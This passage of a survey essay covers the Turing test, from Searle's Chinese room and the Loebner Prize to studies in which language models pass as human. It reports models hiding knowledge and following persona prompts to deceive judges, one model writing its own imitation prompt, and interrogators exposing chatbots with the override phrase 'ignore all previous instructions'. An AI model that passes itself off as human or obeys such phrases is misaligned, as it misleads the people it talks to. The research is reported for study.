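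Shieber's calculation rules out only one kind of unintelligent machine, the complete table. Block pointed out that real people in a long test misread questions, get bored and complain about the test, so a machine could do as well as most of them with a few stored trees of conversation and some of ELIZA's tricks. He also imagined a computer that predicted what you would type by working out the path of every particle in your body. It would need no table and could keep up a conversation for years. Shieber says that he has defeated Block's argument against the test but that another argument may still succeed.

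### The Chinese room

Block judges his machine unintelligent because what it does is so simple, but John Searle's argument, if it works, applies to any program. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle began with a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, though the story never says so. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story.

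Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to identify symbols by shape alone and choose which ones to hand out when others come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call the symbols they give him stories and questions, and the symbols he returns answers. In time he becomes so quick at following the rules, and the programmers write such good ones, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He would pass a Turing test in Chinese without understanding a word of it. Since he does everything that a computer running the program would do, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding.

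Dneprov (1961), a Soviet physicist and science-fiction writer, had used much the same idea earlier in his story *The Game*. A stadium full of young mathematicians pass zeros and ones to each other according to rules. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knew.

The most common answer to Searle, which he calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the stores of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, who still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

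That last step is open to doubt. Suppose that someone memorises a chess program written as rules for manipulating numbers. This person might beat strong players without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with chess, yet it would be strange to say that no chess was being played. Searle can accept this and insist that understanding takes more than the right moves, but then his thought experiment relies on that view and so cannot establish it. He accuses his opponents of the same fault, and he seems to be right. They credit the system with understanding because it passes the Turing test, when the dispute is over whether passing is enough.

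Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and legs to connect its symbols to the world. Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and some of his replies move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand the symbols. Another proposal was a program that copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the nerve cells with water pipes and has a man open and close the valves. He thinks that such a simulation copies the pattern of the firing but not the brain's power to cause understanding. He does not say what gives the brain this power, and he allows that a different chemistry, such as that of Martians, might have it too.

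Turing had told Jefferson that we have only behaviour to go on with other people too. Searle replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. Elsewhere he concedes that if a robot behaved like a human over a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. That is close to Moor's view that passing is good evidence which later discoveries can overturn, but they disagree about which discoveries would overturn it. For Searle, it is enough to learn that the robot runs a program.

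In a 1978 reply to Moor, Douglas Stalker argued that the best explanation for a machine passing the test is that it is following a computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence explains the result at least as well. The two explanations are compatible unless Searle is right that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

Unlike Searle, Block holds that a system that manipulates symbols can be intelligent if its states affect one another as ours do. But near the end of his 1981 paper, he suggested that a robot that worked out its behaviour from a complete theory of your psychology might not be thinking. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that this went too far.

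### Thinkers that would fail

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, opened "Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test" (1990) with a fable about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there want to know what flight is. They decide that a candidate can fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull when each is tracked on a separate radar screen. Helicopters and bats fly but fail this test. French thought that Turing's game tests for thinking as people do it, just as the philosophers' test is for flying as seagulls do it.

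French argued that an interrogator could always expose a machine that had not lived a human life by asking questions that draw on associations people never learned deliberately. In one of his rating games, the interrogator asks for a mark from 0 to 10 for "Flugblogs" as the name of a new breakfast cereal, and another for "Flugblogs" as the name of big air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water. Most people have never considered the question but still think it is a bad name for a cereal. Another game asks for ratings of dry leaves as hiding places or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. The interrogator puts the same questions to a sample of people beforehand, and the witness whose marks are further from theirs is probably the machine. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French added that typed questions can reveal even physical differences, so only a physical, social and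 behavioural "carbon copy" of a person could pass.

French has good grounds for denying that a thinker must be able to pass. Even Shieber, who defends the test, calls the arguments for this simple and uncontroversial. French's forecast has held up less well. GPT-4.5 has no body and had no childhood, yet interrogators in five-minute games picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. The interrogators did not use rating games, so the results don't show how GPT-4.5 would have scored on them. But ratings for "Flugblogs" reflect patterns in how people use words, and a language model learns from an immense amount of human writing. French anticipated this difficulty. In "Dusting Off the Turing Test", published in *Science* in 2012, he described an odd effect people notice when they press their hands together with the middle fingers folded down. He asked whether a machine with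 vast records of human life might one day answer even questions about such effects, and whether that would make it intelligent. In *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he recommended that computers interact with people instead of imitating them.

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford wanted their field to drop the test. In "Turing Test Considered Harmful" (1995), they objected that its result depends on how good the judge is, and that it rewards a failure to find a difference, which a careless experimenter can easily produce. They thought the test was even worse as a goal, because engineers who pursue it spend their time disguising machines as people. A machine that calculates perfectly, for example, has to hide that ability, as Turing's imagined witness does when it gets a sum wrong. Hayes and Ford wanted machines that extend human abilities instead. In a 1998 *Scientific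 American* article, they pointed out that people learned to build aircraft after they gave up copying birds.

This is hard to fault as advice to engineers, but it doesn't address the test's value as evidence. Moor wanted to know what to conclude if a machine did pass, and he said that people's interest in the game does not come from the fact that "a computer might learn to play yet another game". Dennett agreed that people had misused the proposal, but he blamed philosophers for using it as a pretext for "definitional haggling" over imaginary counterexamples. He thought the test itself "plenty strong enough".

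### Language models that pass

A language model cannot get through a five-minute test by retrieving whole conversations from storage, though people who dismiss one as a parrot can sound as if they think it does. A model made up of a trillion 16-bit numbers has room for a complete table of replies to only about nine words from the interrogator. If it keeps talking sensibly for five minutes, it must be doing something that works for remarks nobody anticipated. This doesn't settle how good its method is. A model can also reuse pieces of the text it learned from, and Shieber's calculation doesn't show how much of a fluent reply is reused.

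In "LLMs, Turing tests and Chinese rooms" (2025), the philosopher Emma Borg observes that people arguing about language models have struggled to get beyond Turing's and Searle's thought experiments. She examines what sceptics think gives words their meaning, particularly their demand that words be robustly connected to the things they stand for. Searle's robot was an early attempt to supply that connection.

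In "Going Whole Hog" (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue without reservation that language models have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from plain observations, such as that a model answers questions and makes suggestions, and reason that something that answers questions knows things, that knowing involves believing, and that acting involves intending. They call it a fallacy to say that a model is "just" predicting the next word, because it could do that and also have beliefs. They add that mistakes don't rule out a mind, since people make them too.

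A sceptic would object that answering questions is little evidence of knowledge if it means only printing a suitable reply, which ELIZA also did. Kartik Talamadupula, an AI researcher, argues along these lines. He says that the model is really completing text, and that people are interpreting this when they describe it as answering questions or reasoning logically.

Rapaport (2026), quoting Talamadupula in *Has AI Succeeded?*, compares describing a model's output as nothing but statistical prediction to describing human thought as nothing but nerve cells firing. In daily life we pay attention to what people do and say, not to their nerve cells, and that is also the most practical way to deal with a model. Rapaport thinks how a system passes a Turing test is irrelevant, because the judge sees only the output. He likens the judges to those in a television cooking contest, who can say which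 dish they preferred but not who is the best chef.

Rapaport also thinks it is a mistake to ask whether "the" test has been passed, because the answer depends on the judge. A credulous judge has an ordinary chat and notices nothing wrong, while an incredulous judge is an expert who probes for particular weaknesses. He finds that the public has accepted language models but that incredulous judges generally have not. People who take the AI summary at the top of a page of search results as the answer to their question have acted as judges without knowing it.

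Rapaport's claim about process is true of the judge's position, but it does not answer Block, who never denied that judges see only output and asked whether they might be wrong. Rapaport partly agrees that they might, since he says that language models may not be intelligent and that their output is not yet trustworthy. He cares more about what happens when people treat the models as intelligent, and for that purpose the judges' reaction matters more than whether the models are intelligent.

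Rapaport also raises a problem for Turing's sonnet examination. Turing thought it would be impressive if a witness could explain why "a spring day" would not do. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in translating a text about the mathematician Vera T. Sós, and it replied that Vera is a female name. The explanation is sensible, but it may be a plausible reason that the model produced afterwards and not the actual one. Rapaport compares it to the stories that some split-brain patients, whose brain halves surgeons have disconnected, tell to explain what they have just done. A good explanation from a machine or a person is therefore weaker evidence than Turing supposed.

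### Judges that are not human

French and Block both complained that the test measures machines against people. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines a test for any two agents, A and B, neither of which has to be human. An agent is anything that exchanges messages. B talks to an unknown partner, which half the time is another copy of B and half the time is A under instructions to imitate B. A passes if B identifies its partner correctly no more than 50% of the time, plus a small allowance. Turing's original question is roughly the case in which B is human.

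Passing the test does not always rank agents in order of ability. Even if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A may not be able to imitate C, because A has only shown that it can fool B, and C may ask different questions. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that A can imitate C under special conditions. One is that B, when judging, sometimes asks its partner to imitate C and then questions it just as C would. When imitation does not carry over in this way, they give each agent a score like a chess rating, based on how it does against all the others.

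They tried this with nine language models. The scores ranked the models in much the same order as standard benchmarks do, although the games used no fixed questions. The models that judged looked for telltale habits of style, and they asked about science, mathematics and logic more often than human interrogators do. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6 while Claude judged. When Claude asked Gemini whether it was performing, Gemini admitted that an earlier remark about Dostoevsky and the smell of ozone had been "extremely stylized". Claude said it was more suspicious because the replies matched so well what Claude should sound like, but it then decided that it was talking to Claude.

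Nine models released at around the same time are a small sample, and the agreement with benchmarks may not hold for agents that differ more. The new test also does not answer Block's objection, since a complete table of B's replies would pass it. French's seagull objection applies too. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe a B whose copies all know a secret password. An imitator that can do everything else B can do will fail as soon as B asks for the password. The researchers avoid this problem by letting the imitator question a copy of B beforehand, so that it can ask for the password. An imitator that cannot change its own writing style would still fail, however able it was.

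## What has happened when the test was run?

Entrants in the first public Turing tests copied the methods of ELIZA, although Joseph Weizenbaum had not written it to play the imitation game. Almost sixty years after he wrote the program, Jones and Bergen used it to check that their judges could tell a machine from a person at all.

### How ELIZA made a reply

Weizenbaum explained the method in *ELIZA* by imagining a foreigner with a good ear and very little English. Someone tells him, "It seems that you hate me." He understands only "you" and "me" but wants to look interested, so he drops the beginning, swaps the two words he knows and answers, "What makes you think I hate you?"

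ELIZA does the same with a pair of rules. The first, (0 YOU 0 ME), takes a sentence apart. Each 0 stands for any number of words, so the rule fits every sentence that ends in "me" and has "you" somewhere before it. It splits this one into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The second rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), builds the reply by putting the third piece in place of the 3. The same two rules would turn "I can tell you despise me" into "What makes you think I despise you", and neither depends on what "despise" means. If a sentence doesn't fit, the program tries other rules for the same key word, the last of which fits any sentence containing that word.

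Weizenbaum had the program play a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient then credits the therapist with knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia, a role that excuses even more of a program's failures. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at picking out the program. They could not ask questions of their own to try to expose it. Weizenbaum responded with a mock model of autism that never answered at all, and noted that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.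 Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, gave the name "PARRY's finesse" to choosing a character whose ordinary behaviour hides the program's failures.

### The Loebner Prize

On 8 November 1991, Boston's Computer Museum hosted a tournament billed as the first real Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, established its prize. Daniel Dennett chaired the committee, Weizenbaum sat on it, and Shieber and Ned Block were among the referees.

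The committee knew that no program of the time could survive open questioning, so it gave each program and each human witness a single topic. The judges had to stick to that topic and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computing. After almost two hours of trouble with rented equipment, the organisers went ahead with six programs and only two of the four planned human witnesses, and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

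Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for computers and those they took for people. On average, both humans ranked above every program. But in eight of 60 verdicts on programs, the judge put the program on the human side of the line. The judges gave five of those eight verdicts to the winner, Joseph Weintraub's program, and one newspaper ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel". Weintraub then advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test, until Dennett threatened to sue. Three judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, a human answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, and at least one reasoned that no human would know that much about him.

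The topic of Weintraub's program was "whimsical conversation", which Shieber pointed out is a style rather than a topic. It meant that nonsense from the program could be excused as whimsy. Much of what the program printed was ELIZA's method done badly. When a judge complained, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?", its reply ended with "difficult for you aren't i?" At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back, and then asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both.

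Shieber thought that restricting the topic had ruined the test without putting a clear one in its place. Turing chose conversation because it can cover any subject, and nobody could say where a topic ended. The referees tried asking whether a remark was one you might make to a stranger on an aeroplane. When the topic was Washington, a question about zoos seemed acceptable and one about whether the city was bigger than a breadbasket did not, but it was harder to decide whether a question about marmosets was on topic.

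Shieber also doubted that a yearly prize could help research. In 1959 the British engineer Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight, and a team won it in 1977. The underlying science already existed and only had to be put together. Shieber then imagined an annual prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day. The first winner would have worn big springs on his shoes, and the next would have built bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee would have announced little progress. Robert Epstein, who organised the 1991 event, did conclude from it that conversation programs had made little progress since ELIZA. Shieber was right that progress would come from elsewhere. The programs that eventually passed came out of research on language models, which nobody built to win the Loebner Prize.

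The organisers later dropped the limits on topic, so by 1997, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*, entrants had to be ready to talk about anything. That year's winner, CONVERSE, expressed strong views about a lesbian couple whom Bill Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. The 1998 winner used PARRY's tactic, posing as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and calling for rescue online.

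### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human. The judges held five-minute conversations on any topic with a human and a machine at the same time. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics who organised the event, said in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

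Eugene was supposed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. One of its developers, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy that age could claim to know anything without being expected to know everything. Being Ukrainian also excused his odd English. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson chatted with the program, he asked whether someone could build a more convincing chatbot by searching the web for plausible answers. *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* records that the program agreed by repeating most of his question, broke off to say that it hoped it had a right to its own opinion, and proposed changing the subject.

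The claim that Eugene Goostman passed the test relied on a 30% threshold taken from Turing's forecast about the year 2000. HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* accused the organisers of confusing that forecast with his criterion, the error rate in the man-woman game. The program fooled ten of the 30 judges, the smallest number above 30%, so one fewer would have missed the organisers' threshold. If judges could not tell which of two witnesses was human, about half of them would pick the machine.

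Shieber rejected the claim that the test had been passed in a blog post, *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* objects to counting judges at all, arguing that a real pass would take a lifelong ability to converse like a human pen-pal. The title borrows Turing's remark about polls, but that remark was about finding out what words mean, and his game does depend on how often interrogators go wrong. A better complaint is that five minutes with a chatbot that plays a boy and changes the subject gives an interrogator very little evidence.

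### Jones and Bergen's games

Language models made it possible to run the test without a character that had to excuse gibberish. In 2023, more than 1.5 million people played an online version, chatting for two minutes with either a person or a model and then guessing which it was. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that they were right in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of those against a machine. In a later experiment with one witness at a time, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time.

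In a test with a single witness, the interrogator has to compare the witness with an idea of how people talk, and an interrogator who is inclined to say "human" will say it about every witness. In a three-party test, the interrogator always has a real person to compare the machine with. Interrogators in three-party tests spotted earlier language models more than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen released their three-party study as a preprint in 2025 and published it in the journal PNAS in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates at their own university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held two conversations side by side for up to five minutes, then named the human and gave a reason. The software delayed the machine's messages according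 to their length so that its speed would not reveal it. Across the 1,023 games, the median was eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with and without the "persona" prompt, which instructed them to act like a young introvert who uses slang. The researchers had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand, and this one did best. The *win rate* is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, and 50% is chance.

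| Machine witness | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Both, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

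The students were harder to fool than the online participants, whichever machine they faced. They shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang. Their average age was 21, against 39 for the online group, so they may also have been better at spotting a machine posing as a young person. Still, they judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, over a fellow student, in more than two games out of three.

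### What counts as a pass

A machine passes the test when researchers look for a difference between it and a person and don't find one. They can miss a real difference if the interrogators are bored and click at random, which would give any machine a win rate of about 50%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. It won only 23% of its games, so most of the interrogators were paying attention. ELIZA is easy to identify, so GPT-4o without a persona, which writes fluent English, is a better check. It won only 21%.

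Even with attentive judges, a verdict of "no significant difference" covers quite a range of ability when there are few games. Online interrogators picked GPT-4.5 without the persona in 32 of 76 games, or 42%, and chance alone could explain why that fell short of 50%. If they had played twice as many games with the same win rate, the same statistical test would have counted the model as failing. The students picked LLaMa with the persona in 49 of 108 games, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

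The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona does not depend on this reasoning, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. But interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time, which implies that they could tell the two witnesses apart and mislabelled them. Reversing every verdict would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so two real people would not split the verdicts evenly either. They think that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

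### What the judges asked and what they relied on

Most interrogators did not question the witnesses the way Turing imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games, and asked the witness outright whether it was human in 19%.

Few interrogators used the methods that went with the most accurate verdicts. These were writing something strange, such as random letters, and using a known trick to make a chatbot drop its role, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Weintraub suggested similar methods in 1991, when the Loebner rules banned them. Jones and Bergen caution that the people who thought of these methods may simply have been better interrogators. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful. People have written a great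 deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and the models learned from it.

When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Some said they could "just tell". Interrogators were more accurate when they judged by how directly a witness dealt with questions or by what the witness didn't know. One correctly chose a witness who was ignorant of something that "any AI should know". To be judged human, a machine now has to hide knowledge, as Turing thought it would have to hide its skill at arithmetic.

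This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the win rate measures intelligence. By that measure, GPT-4o is no better than ELIZA, a 1966 program that rearranges sentences, and GPT-4.5 without the persona is not significantly better either. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without teaching it anything about the world. Jones and Bergen suggest that a lack of intelligence was the main obstacle to seeming human in 1950, and that other differences came to matter more as machines improved at intellectual tasks. In UC San Diego's account of the study, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and Bergen attributes the models' success partly to human-like mistakes.

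Jones and Bergen accept that style helped the models win but deny that it could be the whole explanation, because a machine can pass only by seeming more human than about half of the real people it meets. I think this is half right. ELIZA's result shows that a witness that can't follow a conversation loses. But when both witnesses can follow it, a missing comma may decide which one seems human, and a later test in Finland found almost exactly that.

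### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to fail. They ran the game in Finnish. Models learn from far less Finnish text than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Thirty-six people finished the game in May 2026, each as both judge and human witness. In each of at least three rounds, a judge typed a question, saw a person's answer and ChatGPT 5.2's answer together, and guessed which was the person's. The judge then gave a final verdict. Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three judges were undecided.

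The style of the answers often misled the judges. One judge asked the witnesses what advice they would give their 10-year-old selves. The person recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The model advised worrying less about what other people think, and the judge took it for the human because it had left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 of their question-by-question verdicts, and only two of those were correct. Segersven and Henttonen score each approach from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for guessing. Judging by language scored −0.35, judging by memories, feelings and tastes scored 0.14, and probing for known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29, though the last score could be due to chance.

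Sociologists had earlier used the same game to see whether people could pass as members of a group they did not belong to. Language was the most reliable clue, because people get the local way of talking slightly wrong. ChatGPT 5.2 got it right, which the judges had not expected a machine to do.

### Longer games, prompts and better judges

Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 15-minute games to address the objection that five minutes is too short. They recruited 205 new online participants, who played 396 games and could not stop early. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and won 59% of its games using the same persona. LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA fell to 17%. The number of messages made no difference to how often interrogators were right.

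Interrogators still did poorly in longer games, though the extra time may have helped a little. LLaMa's win rate among online participants was 65% in the short games and 56% in the long ones, a drop that could be chance. In the five-minute study, interrogators also did better against LLaMa in games that lasted longer. The Finnish games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each. There were also only 36 of these games, too few to rule out that judges are right about two-thirds of the time. Jones and Bergen think that questioning a witness for hours might be a more demanding test, but nobody in these studies did so.

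Another objection is that the models succeeded because of the persona prompt, so the credit belongs to the researchers who wrote it. Jones and Bergen answer that every machine needs instructions of some kind, and that a model without any would fail by admitting it was an AI. They also say that developers could train the same behaviour into a model and drop the prompt. They concede that it matters that the models did not work out for themselves how to seem human. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take".

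In the Finnish study, Segersven and Henttonen had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt. They explained the experiment and asked for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. The model's prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone. It recommended incomplete sentences, forgotten details and light sarcasm, and warned against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. So by 2026 a model could work out how to imitate a person credibly, at least when asked. The researchers acknowledge that the added instruction may have helped, since length can be a giveaway. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people joined group discussions with language models and could still pick out the machines, whose messages were on average more than three times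 as long as the humans'.

The judges in all these games were ordinary members of the public or students. Jones and Bergen found that knowing more about language models, or using chatbots more often, did not make interrogators consistently more accurate. The researchers did not recruit experts, pay people for being right or let them practise with feedback, and they suggest that others should. Expertise in the subject of the conversation may matter more than expertise in AI. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. But the psychiatrists who read PARRY's transcripts were also experts in their subject, and they could not reliably tell the program from real patients.

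### Pictures, colours and machine judges

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues extended the Turing test beyond conversation in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 26 October 2026. They used three language tasks (describing pictures, word association and conversation) and three visual ones (naming the main colour in a scene, naming objects in it and predicting where people will look). They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI models and ran 72,191 tests, with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges.

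The test was whether a judge could tell the source of a response, regardless of its accuracy. A model that names the right colour can fail if people usually get that colour wrong. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, reports that human judges were close to guessing on several tasks, particularly picture descriptions and word association. The models were worse at imitating where people look. People are quite consistent about this, while the models sometimes picked out statistically likely details that a person would ignore.

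The AI judges, simple programs that the researchers had trained on examples of human and machine responses, did much better than the human judges on most tasks. In word association, they identified the machine's answers 91% of the time, compared with 47% for people. A human judge can learn almost nothing from a single word, but a program that has seen many answers can learn which words machines tend to use more often. Machine and human answers therefore differed in ways that the human judges could not see, and a pass shows only that a particular kind of judge found no difference.

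General-purpose AI models do badly as judges, although the Harvard Business School AI Institute concludes that machines are far better than people at spotting each other. Its conclusion holds for programs trained on the task. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports a study in which seven chatbots caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that people judging spoken conversations were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45% and the best reached 63%. Several of the nine were biased and labelled most conversations as human.

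## Does solving one puzzle show intelligence?

The result of a Turing test depends on its interrogators, who may make small talk or take a missing comma as a sign that they are talking to a human. A puzzle avoids that weakness because anyone can check the answer. People already use puzzles to judge each other's intelligence, and an hour-long test can affect which school a child attends or who gets a job. Whether a machine's score deserves the same trust depends on why a person's score deserves it.

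### Why a score says something about a person

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts how later researchers found the same pattern across many tests, populations and cultures. They often summarise it with the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people, typically 40–60%. Spearman called the general factor behind the pattern *g*. It predicts job performance, education and health, and versions of *g* calculated from independently devised sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

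When test scores are correlated, one score helps predict others. If two tests correlate at 0.5, the best guess about someone who scores 15 points above average on the first is that they will score 7.5 points above average on the second. The guess will often be wrong for a particular person, but it is better than having no information. For the same reason, an employer can learn something from a number puzzle about how well an applicant would do a job that involves no number puzzles.

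Psychologists still argue about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman attributed this to a general ability, *g*, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that any two tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities, which would make scores correlate even if no general ability existed. Under either explanation, a score on one test helps predict scores on others, as long as the person has not already seen the questions. A child who memorises the answer sheet gets a high score that predicts almost nothing about how they will do on other tests.

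### Working out the odds

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has general ability, and that a system with general ability would solve a certain puzzle 80% of the time. To know how much a success should change the 20% estimate, the observer also has to estimate how often a system without general ability would solve the puzzle.

Suppose first that the alternative is a program built for this puzzle, which solves it 90% of the time. Of 1,000 systems, 200 have general ability, and 160 of those solve the puzzle. Of the 800 purpose-built programs, 720 solve it. Systems with general ability therefore account for 160 of the 880 successes, or about 18%. The observer learns almost nothing from a success, and the estimate even drops slightly, from 20% to 18%, because the purpose-built programs solve this puzzle slightly more often.

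Now suppose that nobody foresaw the puzzle and that a narrow program would solve it only 5% of the time. The 160 general systems still succeed, but only 40 of the 800 narrow ones do. Success now raises the estimated chance that a system is general to 160 out of 200, or 80%.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. The observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the system is general and multiplies them by the general system's chance of success divided by the narrow system's. For the prepared puzzle this ratio is 0.8/0.9, and the odds become 2 to 9. For the unforeseen puzzle it is 0.8/0.05, or 16, and the odds become 4 to 1.

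The two cases could have the same puzzle and the same answer, and differ only in whether someone prepared the system for the puzzle, so an observer who sees only the answer can't tell how strongly it suggests intelligence. These numbers are invented, and in real cases the narrow program's chance of success is the hardest to estimate, because people tend to imagine how an untalented person would do. Some researchers try to keep that chance low by designing puzzles that are hard to prepare for, such as ARC-AGI-2. The model Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

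### A program with a nearly average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, where the average person scores about 100.

Like ELIZA, the program looks for key words. If a question contains "what", "which" or "insert" along with "number" or "sequence", the program treats it as a number-sequence question. It then checks the numbers for patterns that test writers often use, such as adding a fixed amount each time, and works out the next number. It answers word questions by brute-force search. To find two letters that finish a word starting with "wi" and begin a word ending in "nt", it searches a word list until it finds a fit, such as "re", for "wire" and "rent".

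Sanghi and Dowe listed nine common types of question. The program could handle sequences with the last item missing and most of the word completions. For the other types, including number grids, compass directions and codes, they had only sketched a method. When they couldn't enter a multiple-choice question, as with pictures, they gave the program the average mark that guessing would earn. They also rewrote most of the questions by hand before typing them in.

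The program's scores averaged 96 but ranged from 59 to 112.5. Eight of the twelve tests came from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and on those the program scored between 95 and 112.5. On the other four it scored 108, 84, 60 and 59. It did well on tests heavy in mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that needed general knowledge and language. A person who averaged 105 on Eysenck's tests would be very unlikely to score 59 on another test. Sanghi and Dowe thought a program should not depend on the particular test, so the result was poor by their own standard.

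The program showed that an ordinary score on many published IQ tests doesn't require general ability. It relied on 960 lines of rules written for the usual questions. People rarely prepare that way, so the tests can still be useful for them. Sanghi and Dowe suggested that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes little intelligence. The tester reads out a fixed list of questions, whatever the previous answers were, whereas Turing's interrogator can follow up on anything.

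In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have a "unique battery" of tests written for a computer, and doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the 2003 program had already taken up the challenge. But its programmers had studied the types of question in the published tests it took, which nobody could have done for the tests Detterman proposed.

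### A robot that found out it could speak

The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a test of self-consciousness based on an old puzzle about a king's wise men. Each wise man has to work out the colour of his own hat, but can see only the others' hats. In Floridi's version, three robots each get one of five pills. Two of the pills make a robot unable to speak and three do nothing. The robots don't know which kind they got, and each has to say which it received and prove it.

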